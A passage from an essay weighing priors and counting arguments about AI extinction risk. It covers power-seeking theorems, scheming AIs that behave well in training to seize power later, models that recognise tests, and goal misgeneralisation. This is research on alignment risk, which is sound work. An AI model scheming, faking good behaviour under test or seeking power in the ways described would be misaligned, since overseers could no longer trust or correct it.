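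Patel then asked why all sorts of drives should be equally likely. Yudkowsky answered that an alien who had watched 10,000 planets would know what range of results to expect. He said that seeing how humans turned out helps us a little, even though they are our only example. We would not be surprised to meet aliens who feel intense pleasure when they mate, or who love some food that does them no good. They might play Go, but not on a 19-by-19 board, and he would give about two-to-one odds that their board had an odd number of lines.

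This answer no longer spreads probability evenly over all computations. If all drives were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the next evolved species from seeing one, just as we learn nothing about the next ball's colour from drawing ten white balls if every sequence of colours is equally likely. Yudkowsky went on to say that we will end up in "some random weird place around this loss function". That is a large concession, because "around" implies that some goals are far more likely than others.

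Yudkowsky still expects nearly all the places in that region to be fatal. Earlier in the conversation he said that the universe with the most predictable text has no humans in it. Patel suggested that an AI might keep people around as a source of text to predict. Yudkowsky replied that with no people left there would be nothing of theirs to predict, and that every extra detail in a hopeful scenario makes it less probable. The second point is sound about any one scenario, but it applies equally to any one fatal scenario, so the comparison that matters is between the total probability of the hopeful scenarios and that of the fatal ones.

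*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for basing this part of their case on an analogy with evolution rather than on a theory that data could refute. Evolution is a single example, and it selected genomes, whereas training adjusts a model's behaviour directly. Evolution is therefore weak evidence about how far an AI's goals will drift, though it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another.

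### Theorems about random goals

Some of an AI's behaviour might be predictable even if its goal is not. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

Suppose the agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, which lets it choose one of ten other states and stay there for ever. Suppose also that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, which Turner and colleagues call the maximum-entropy distribution. Each of the 11 final states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that maximises its average reward over time avoids shutdown ten times out of eleven. The paper applies the same reasoning as for the best configuration, but to the agent's actions instead of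 the final arrangement of atoms.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. If each goal gives every state a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such value. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two values. In many environments, having more options gives an agent more power in this sense, and gaining power helps achieve most goals.

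Here "most" means most of the versions produced by taking any assignment of rewards to states and swapping the rewards around in every possible way. At the fork, a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else has 11 versions, and the agent goes right in ten of them. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that this gives every version equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. For example, an engineer who wants a machine that switches itself off will write the one version that does it. The researchers accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

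The original theorems cover only agents that act perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to any way of making decisions that depends only on expected utility, including imperfect ones. Neither result is about human extinction. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

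In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar assumptions but reaches a much weaker conclusion. He considers an agent that assigns a number to each way the world could be, based on how much it likes that world. He assumes three things about our uncertainty over these numbers: we expect the same value for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another.

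Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If it has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts. So if there are several acts, none is close to certain to be chosen, whatever the acts are. Gallow found that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to keep its options open.

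Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires tends to keep its options open agrees with Turner and colleagues. If ten prizes are offered one a day and taking a prize ends the game, such an agent waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. But Gallow shows that keeping options open can mean risking death. Suppose the agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. It will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

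The probability that an agent starts by gathering resources depends on how we divide its options into plans. If 90 of its 100 plans start that way and any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, the chosen plan will start that way 90% of the time. One could object that comparing acts in pairs misses this. But we can split "gather resources" into as many plans as we like by adding details, and we can do the same to "fetch the milk", so anyone who uses the 90% figure has to justify counting the plans that way.

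The condition that we can learn nothing about one world's value from another's is also unrealistic. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will almost certainly like one with a million and one. Gallow concludes that the biases he found support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best, and that we need empirical work on what AIs will desire.

How strongly an AI wants something matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which often seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. In the table's square-root row, too, even a small positive weight on people is enough to save them. The comparison with states is less reassuring for an AI that gives people no weight at all, such as one that cares only about paperclips.

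### Counting schemers

The best-known argument of this type about real training methods concerns scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AIs. An AI that wants paperclips, staples, or happiness for everyone until the end of time might do this, because behaving well now could protect its goal from further training. But an AI that performs well without scheming needs a goal close to what the training rewards. There are therefore more goals that produce schemers, and according to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we have reason to think otherwise.

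Carlsmith doesn't put most weight on this strict version. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, treating all restaurants as equally likely gives a 91% chance that he had Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, so if we don't know his tastes, we may be inclined to move towards equal probabilities for the two cuisines. In the same way, training might favour one type of AI even if the other type has many more members.

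Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls a hazy version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer that does well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. Overall, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks.

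Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the idea that the large number of possible goals also creates a problem for schemers. Once an AI behaves well only as a tactic, any other ambitious goal would produce the same behaviour, so training no longer favours the goal it has. That goal might then drift from paperclips to staples, and then to something else. If it does, behaving well was a poor way to protect it, and a clever AI might see no reason to scheme.

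Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the argument by applying it to a case we can check, a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. The numbers 0 to 9,999 form 100 million possible pairs with 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign one of those sums to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions give the right answer to all 992 problems, and almost all of those get nearly all the other problems wrong. If every function that fits the 992 problems were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. In practice, such networks learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

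Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing scores 50%. An ordinary network trained on the same task scored 98.5%, even though its training passed close to many of the bad networks.

They conclude from this that the principle of indifference should be rejected altogether. They also hold that the hazy version relies on it as much as the strict one, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The example supports only part of this. It shows that counting functions gives badly wrong predictions, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect. It doesn't show that training avoids schemers, because a schemer also gets the right answers in training and may go on getting them until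 it has a chance to seize power.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal we could count separately from its behaviour. On their view, a network learns many habits for different situations, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise them. Huemer's proposal to give equal probabilities to whatever is most basic would then have us count behaviours, and that method fails for addition. But describing a network as having a goal can still be the best way to forecast what it will do. We predict a chess program's moves in a new position better by assuming it is trying to win than by consulting a table of its past moves, whether or not any part of the program stores that goal.

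### What should be counted

Evan Hubinger, whose work did much to start the debate about deceptive AIs, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings a network could have, rather than the functions it could compute. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and many different settings of them can compute the same function.

He illustrated this with points on a straight line. A learner could find the line, or it could memorise each point and do anything elsewhere. There are a huge number of ways to do either. Finding the line seems to allow only one, but many different programs can produce it, because any instructions that the line doesn't need can be whatever you like.

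Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A program for the line uses 10 bits and ignores the other 90, so there are 2^90 such programs. A program that memorises the points uses 60 bits to store them and 40 to set its output elsewhere, so there are 2^40 of these. The memorisers compute about a trillion different functions and the line is only one, but about 10^15 times as many programs compute the line. If we count programs rather than functions, we should therefore expect networks to generalise.

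The same method gives less definite results for schemers. Suppose the designers' intended goal takes 20 bits to specify. A schemer can have any goal, so it doesn't need those 20 bits, but it does need extra bits for the reasoning that links its goal to behaving well in training. If that reasoning takes 10 bits, schemers outnumber AIs with the intended goal by about 1,000 to 1. If it takes 30, the ratio is reversed. Carlsmith guesses that the reasoning adds more bits than the free choice of goal removes. Any capable AI needs concepts such as honesty and human values to understand the world, so specifying a goal in terms of them may take only a few more bits. Nobody has measured how many bits the intended goal or the extra reasoning takes in a real model.

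Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of real networks, but that we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose answered that the correct calculation uses the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters, and that this is no longer a counting argument. They nearly agree, since both want the base measure to come from how people actually make networks, and neither thinks an even spread over functions is adequate.

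*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares goals with Bertrand's chords, where the probability depends on how someone draws the chord. A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost any reasonable space of goals or networks contains very few friendly ones. The post's author called that reply a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example from biology. Most DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse probably don't give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution selects for them.

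The count may matter little in the end, judging by the commenter's made-up figures. The commenter gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, then raised it to roughly 20% for one built from a model trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Almost all of that increase comes from beliefs about training.

### What training selects

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly neural networks favour some functions over others. They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all the functions were equally likely, someone who knew the answers for 64 combinations would still have only a 50% chance of guessing each of the other answers correctly.

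Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of untrained networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. There are exponentially more complicated functions, but the networks' bias towards simple ones was strong enough to offset this. When they increased the spread of the random parameters, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well. They could also predict quite accurately which functions training would produce by combining the bias of untrained networks with how well each function fitted the data.

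Larger networks have too many functions to list. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimated how much of parameter space behaves like a given trained network. They moved away from the network in random directions, measured how far they could go before its behaviour changed noticeably, and calculated a volume from those distances. Small differences in distance change the volume enormously. With a million parameters, a region 1% wider in every direction has about 10^4321 times the volume. They found that overfitted networks, which matched their training examples but generalised badly, occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. This helps to explain how training gets past the bad networks near its path. It also supports Hubinger's view of what to count, although Belrose had argued against that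 view.

An AI that favours simple functions can still learn one that people don't want. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether the coin was there or not. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Spreading probability evenly over possible goals would not have predicted that the AI would learn a goal so closely related to the right one, or that so small a change to the training data would correct it.

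These experiments used small tasks. For large language models, the best evidence concerns how they behave in situations unlike their training. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved a model's results on the test but not on separate audits.

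If all patterns of behaviour that fit the training were equally likely, advice given to other people would have no effect on the model's own behaviour. So this result, like the one for addition, is strong evidence against an even spread. But it doesn't show that training reliably works. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internals, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

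Both findings fit Yudkowsky's phrase about a weird place around the loss function better than they fit his even spread over computations. They don't show how wide that region is or how much of it is fatal. An AI that moves right when it should collect a coin does no harm in a video game, but an equally small error in the goal of a system that could rearrange the solar system might leave no room for people. How small the error must be to avoid that depends partly on the difference between the two lower rows of the table, which nobody has measured for any AI.

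Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence against scheming than it looks, because a schemer that recognises a test would behave well too. The situation that matters most for extinction is one in which an AI could overpower everyone. Developers can describe or simulate that situation, but they can't safely test a model by giving it the real opportunity.

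## Weighting by simplicity, or giving a range

When no test can show what a system would do, a forecast depends more on the prior. The two main proposals for replacing an even spread over outcomes are to give more weight to outcomes with short descriptions and to use a set of priors instead of a single one.

### Short programs

Ray Solomonoff published the first proposal in 1964. In it, a hypothesis is a computer program that prints a record of observations. Its prior weight is 2^(−length), where length is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

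Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers, one with random digits and one with all 9s. An even spread gives each a probability of about one in 10^1000. But a phrase of about 25 characters, or about 200 bits, fully describes the row of 9s. A typical random number has no description much shorter than its own digits, which take about 3,322 bits. The simplicity prior therefore makes the row of 9s about 10^940 times as probable as the random number.

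The same weighting works for histories. An outside observer could write 1 for each day humans are alive and 0 for each day they are not. The record so far would be 73 million 1s. Suppose a program that prints 1 forever takes 20 bits. A program that prints 1 for exactly 73 million days and then switches to 0 also has to contain that number, which takes another 27 bits. Both programs fit the record, but the first has about 130 million times the weight. Extinction tomorrow therefore gets a probability of very roughly one in 100 million, close to what Laplace's rule gives. Unlike the even spread over histories, this prior lets the record change the probability of what happens next.

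The prior also gives some dates extra probability for reasons unrelated to what could cause extinction. For example, it makes extinction on day 100 million, about 74,000 years from now, more likely than on the days around it, because "day 100 million" is a shorter description than most dates near it.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula 2^(−length) by applying the principle of indifference to programs. They give every program of ℓ bits the same probability, 2^(−ℓ). As with Hubinger's 100-bit programs, the unused bits can be anything, so a program that needs only k bits appears 2^(ℓ−k) times and has a total probability of 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^(−ℓ), or 2^(−k). Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. It does show that someone who starts with an even spread over programs can learn from observations, which isn't possible with an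 even spread over outputs. But the derivation still depends on choosing to count programs, and someone who preferred to count outputs would want a reason for that choice.

Another argument for favouring short programs doesn't require a choice of that kind. At most 100 programs can each have a probability of 1% or more, because the total can't exceed 1. There are infinitely many programs, so beyond some length every program must have a probability below 1%, and the same goes for any other threshold. This is true, but it is a weak constraint, because a prior could favour longer programs up to a length of a trillion bits and still satisfy it.

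The best argument for Solomonoff's prior is that it guarantees a limit on how many mistakes a predictor using it can make. Suppose a program of K bits generates the record. The prior then gives the whole record a probability of at least 2^(−K), however long the record gets. Each time the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less to what happens next, the probability of the record at least halves. That can happen at most K times, so if the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes.

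This is an excellent result for most purposes, but it is less reassuring for extinction, where a single mistake can be fatal. The guarantee puts no limit on when the mistakes will happen, and the predictor can never determine that it has made its last one.

### Which programming language?

Nobody can compute this prior. To find the shortest program that prints a record, we would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of them run forever without printing anything useful. No general method can identify those in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior to perfect play in chess, which is also unattainable but still worth approximating. File-compression programs provide a rough approximation, since they look for short descriptions of data. Researchers have used them to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA and to group more than 50 languages into families. But we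 can't use a compressor to find the length of the shortest program in which humans survive the century.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other using an interpreter, a program that translates as it goes. If the interpreter is c bits long, descriptions in the first language are at most c bits longer than in the second. This limit is the same for every hypothesis, so enough evidence can overcome the difference between languages. But even a very short interpreter of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 10^30.

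Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short record, someone could design a language that makes any chosen continuation the most likely. They want to restrict the choice to "natural" languages, which don't give short names to complicated things. A language might count as natural if it has a short interpreter in an agreed reference language, but nobody has agreed on one, and they admit that choosing the most natural reference language would be circular. They also suggest putting all scientific knowledge in front of the record, so that the record is no longer short.

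This second remedy works well for the sunrise. A language that makes it simple to say the Sun will stop rising tomorrow needs a short name for an arbitrary date, and anyone choosing such a language in advance would almost certainly have chosen the wrong date. The remedy helps less with a new technology. Suppose two programs both reproduce all of recorded science and history, and differ only in what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. No existing data can distinguish them, so their relative weight depends entirely on their difference in length. If one is ten bits shorter, it is about a thousand times as probable as the other.

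### Does an unprecedented catastrophe have a probability?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong essay from February 2026, makes a general argument about this problem. It calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical even if we have never seen such an impact, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and move everyone towards the same answer. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical.

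Its example is a dispute about AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky responded with a parody in which AGI is an approaching asteroid and people hope it will make them immortal. The essay treats each framing as a programming language. In Yudkowsky's, stories in which a misaligned AI kills everyone are short. In Bostrom's, those stories need a long translation, and stories in which institutions cope are short. (It adds that neither man has to think this way, and that Bostrom's own analysis tries every probability of catastrophe from 1% to 99%.)

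The argument then has four steps:

1. In one reasonable language, the high-risk theories are simpler. In another, the low-risk theories are.
2. Both groups of theories fit everything that has happened so far about equally well.
3. If the evidence fits both groups equally well, conditioning leaves their relative weights where the prior put them.
4. So the probability of catastrophe depends on the language, and no evidence available before the event will change that.

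The essay's main theorem concerns how far an average over many theories can move when the language used to measure simplicity changes. Suppose the high-risk group of theories gives catastrophe a probability of 90% and the low-risk group gives it 1%. After allowing for any evidence, the first language gives the high-risk group an advantage of d bits, and the second gives the low-risk group the same advantage. In each language, the favoured group then has 2^d/(2^d + 1) of the total weight.

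| Advantage in bits | Probability of catastrophe, first language | Probability of catastrophe, second language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |

Ten bits is little more than one typed character. The difference can't grow indefinitely, because the two advantages together can't exceed the combined length of the interpreters that translate between the languages in each direction. But real interpreters are far longer than 20 bits, so in practice this limit allows almost any disagreement.

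In the comments, a reader argued that aliens whose planet had never been hit by anything could still use physics to work out the danger if they saw a rock the size of the Moon heading straight for it. The essay's author agreed, since the aliens know the mechanism, but said that with AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. The reader also said that people who argue about AI appeal to theories of algorithms, economics and politics, which we can check against ordinary facts, and that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence. The author replied that even a great deal of data is useless if both sides predict all of it, and that the reasoner wouldn't know which laws to simulate.

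The algebra is sound, but it assumes the two most important claims. The first is that reasonable languages reverse the order of the theories. Nobody has written either group of theories as programs and measured their lengths, and the essay only says that "perhaps" the lengths come out this way. A limit on how much two languages can differ doesn't show that they differ that much on this question.

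The second claim is that the evidence fits both groups equally well. One can always make it fit by taking whichever theory best describes the present and attaching a different ending. This works for the asteroid too, since a program can follow the known laws of motion until the last day and then make the asteroid swerve. We ignore that program because the swerve adds bits in any language we would take seriously, and a forecaster can likewise give less weight to arbitrary endings in stories about AI. The two cases differ in degree, because astronomers agree on a theory that makes one ending much simpler to describe than the other, and AI researchers don't agree on such a theory.

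The essay also goes too far in saying that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change the priors. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long, so surviving would be strong evidence against a risk that high. Those years would be uninformative only about dangers that begin with something that hasn't happened yet, such as the first superintelligence.

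The essay also claims that new evidence can drive the two sides apart. When an AI finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that AI is getting out of control, and the other that governments will now take the risk seriously. People do react like this, but the essay's proof relies on evidence changing the odds between any two particular theories by the same factor in every language. Two ideal reasoners can still move in opposite directions on the overall risk, because they weight the theories within each group differently. The length of the translation between their languages limits how far apart they can get.

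The second half of the argument is about defining the catastrophe. If it means "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can confirm it, since humanity might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" must stop at some point, so it will get some of them wrong. This is a difficulty for that definition, but not for extinction by a given date, because a program can run the simulation to 2100 and check whether any humans are alive.

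So the argument supports the conclusion that where people disagree about the mechanism and have little evidence to settle the question, a precise figure mostly reflects which theories the forecaster finds simple. It doesn't show that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability. The essay's suggested remedy, which fits this narrower conclusion well, is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One of its examples is an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Suppose the high-risk theories give such an event a 50% chance within five years and the low-risk theories give it 5%. The odds in favour of the high-risk theories would rise tenfold if it happened in that time and fall by nearly half if it didn't.

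### A set of priors

The second proposal is imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of priors instead of a single one. The person updates each prior on evidence by ordinary conditioning. If the priors give extinction probabilities between 5% and 60%, the person's answer is that range, and they have no opinion about where in that range the truth lies.

Benétreau-Dupin uses such sets to challenge a forecast that seems to come from nothing. The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued that our place in the order of births lets us predict how many humans will ever live. Suppose you are the r-th human, and N humans will live in all. Gott treats every place in the order as equally likely, so your chance of being r-th is 1/N. He also gives N a prior proportional to 1/N. Multiplying the two makes the probability of N proportional to 1/N², so the chance that N is greater than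 x is r/x. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, this gives a 95% chance that the total will be under 2 trillion.

Benétreau-Dupin replaces the single prior with a family of them, proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ greater than 1, and says that the 95% limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. This last claim is a slip, because with these priors the chance that N is greater than x is (r/x)^γ, so the limit approaches Gott's figure of 20r. But the idea works if the set also includes priors that are almost flat up to some maximum M and then fall away. If M is 10^20 people, the 95% limit is about 3.5 × 10^19, and if M is 10^30, it is about 10^29. Since M can be as large as we like, no finite limit holds for every prior in the set, and the set gives no forecast.

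He treats a prediction in cosmology the same way. Physicists expected the energy of empty space to be about 120 orders of magnitude larger than it is. Steven Weinberg and his colleagues assumed that all values that allow galaxies to form were equally likely beforehand, and predicted a value within a few orders of magnitude of the real one. This prediction is much less impressive if we use a set of priors in which each value is favoured by some priors and not by others.

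A range is different from a 50% probability held with little confidence. Suppose someone thinks a new safety law has exactly a 50% chance of reducing the risk of extinction. Even slight evidence in the law's favour, such as one more expert's support, should make them think it is more likely than not to help. Someone whose range is 40% to 70% might move to 41% to 71% on the same evidence, and still couldn't say whether the law is more likely to help than not. Many people's uncertainty about such questions seems to be more like the range.

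Naming a best guess when forced to doesn't show that the person believed it beforehand, any more than picking one of two identical tins shows a preference. This is a reply to the common objection that they could always name one. Averaging the priors in the set would require weighting them, and equal weights bring back the cube factory problem. For example, if the risk of extinction over a century is between 1% and 90%, the midpoint is about 45%. Expressed as a constant yearly risk, the same range is 0.01% to 2.28%, and its midpoint gives a 68% risk over the century.

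Defenders of exact numbers can also point to skilled forecasters, whose precise probabilities for political events do much better than chance. Their success is good evidence against very wide ranges on political questions, but weaker evidence against them on questions about superintelligence, which nobody has a record of forecasting well.

### Why the widest range never narrows

If a range expresses uncertainty, complete uncertainty seems to call for the widest one, from 0 to 1. Norton's three degrees of belief come close to this. But someone who starts with every possible prior can't learn from evidence short of proof.

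Let H be the statement that humans will be extinct by 2100, and let E be any evidence that is possible whether H is true or false. Conditioning multiplies the odds on H by the same factor for every prior:

odds after E = odds before E × p(E|H)/p(E|not H).

Suppose E is a million times more likely if humans survive. A prior that gave odds of a million to one in favor of extinction now gives even odds. But the set also contains a prior that gave odds of 99 million to one, and that prior now gives extinction a probability of 99%. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some prior in the set now gives extinction that probability. E lowers the probability of extinction under each of these priors, yet the range still runs from 0 to 1. More evidence of this kind doesn't narrow the range, because the set always contains a prior extreme enough to offset it.

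The usual reply is that the set should leave out the stubborn priors. Benétreau-Dupin suggests a minimum variance for each prior, which excludes those that are nearly certain from the start, and says that the rest can converge given enough evidence. Carnap's formula for the urn makes it easy to see how this works. Let m be the probability that the first ball is white, and let λ again measure how slowly a person learns. After s white balls in n draws, the chance of another white is (s + λm)/(n + λ). If m can be anything between 0 and 1 and λ can be any positive number, the range never narrows. If we fix λ at 2 and let only m vary, the range runs from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2):

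| Draws so far, all white | Range if λ = 2 | Range if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 10 | 83% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% to 100% | 99.0% to 100% |

This result is attractive because the person has no opinion about the first ball and still learns from the rest. But the answer now depends on the choice of λ, as it did before on the choice of prior, and the table shows how much λ matters after ten draws.

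Knowledge of the process could justify a particular limit. Someone who knows that the urn is well mixed and that nobody is changing its contents has a reason to give the record a lot of weight. Simplicity could also justify a limit. We could admit Solomonoff's prior in every language whose interpreter is shorter than some fixed length, which would leave out languages designed to give a strange ending a short description. This would combine the two proposals, and the range would show how much the choice of language matters. Somebody still has to choose the fixed length, but a range with slightly arbitrary ends seems less arbitrary than a single arbitrary number. Anyone who restricts the set in either way is no longer completely uncertain, because they have assumed that the past is some guide to the future.

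### What a forecaster can say about survival

Neither proposal supports a forecast of near-certain extinction from ignorance alone. The simplicity prior does give some weight to a program that follows the laws of physics until tonight and then scatters every atom in the solar system at random. This program is only slightly longer than one that follows the laws forever, since it also needs a date and an instruction to scatter. If stating the date takes about 27 bits, the program gets at most about one part in 130 million of the lawful program's weight, and it is ruled out if the solar system is still intact in the morning.

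Both proposals allow fairly firm statements about natural causes of extinction. If we count each of the past 200,000 years as a draw and fix λ at 2, the chance of natural extinction next year is between 0 and about 1 in 100,000. For a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, the number of draws is zero, and the same formula gives a range of 0 to 100%. A forecaster who uses the simplicity prior would still have to give a single number, which would depend on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

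A wide range can still be enough to act on. Under the most common decision rule for sets of priors, one option is better than another only if it does better on average under every prior in the set. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if an AI would otherwise kill everyone. The measure is worth taking if the probability that an AI would do so is above 2%. A forecaster whose range is 5% to 60% can therefore recommend it without settling on a number, but one whose range is 0% to 60% can't recommend it or advise against it. The lower end of the range matters most, and to defend a figure of 5% the forecaster needs evidence about how an AI might come to kill people and what could stop it.
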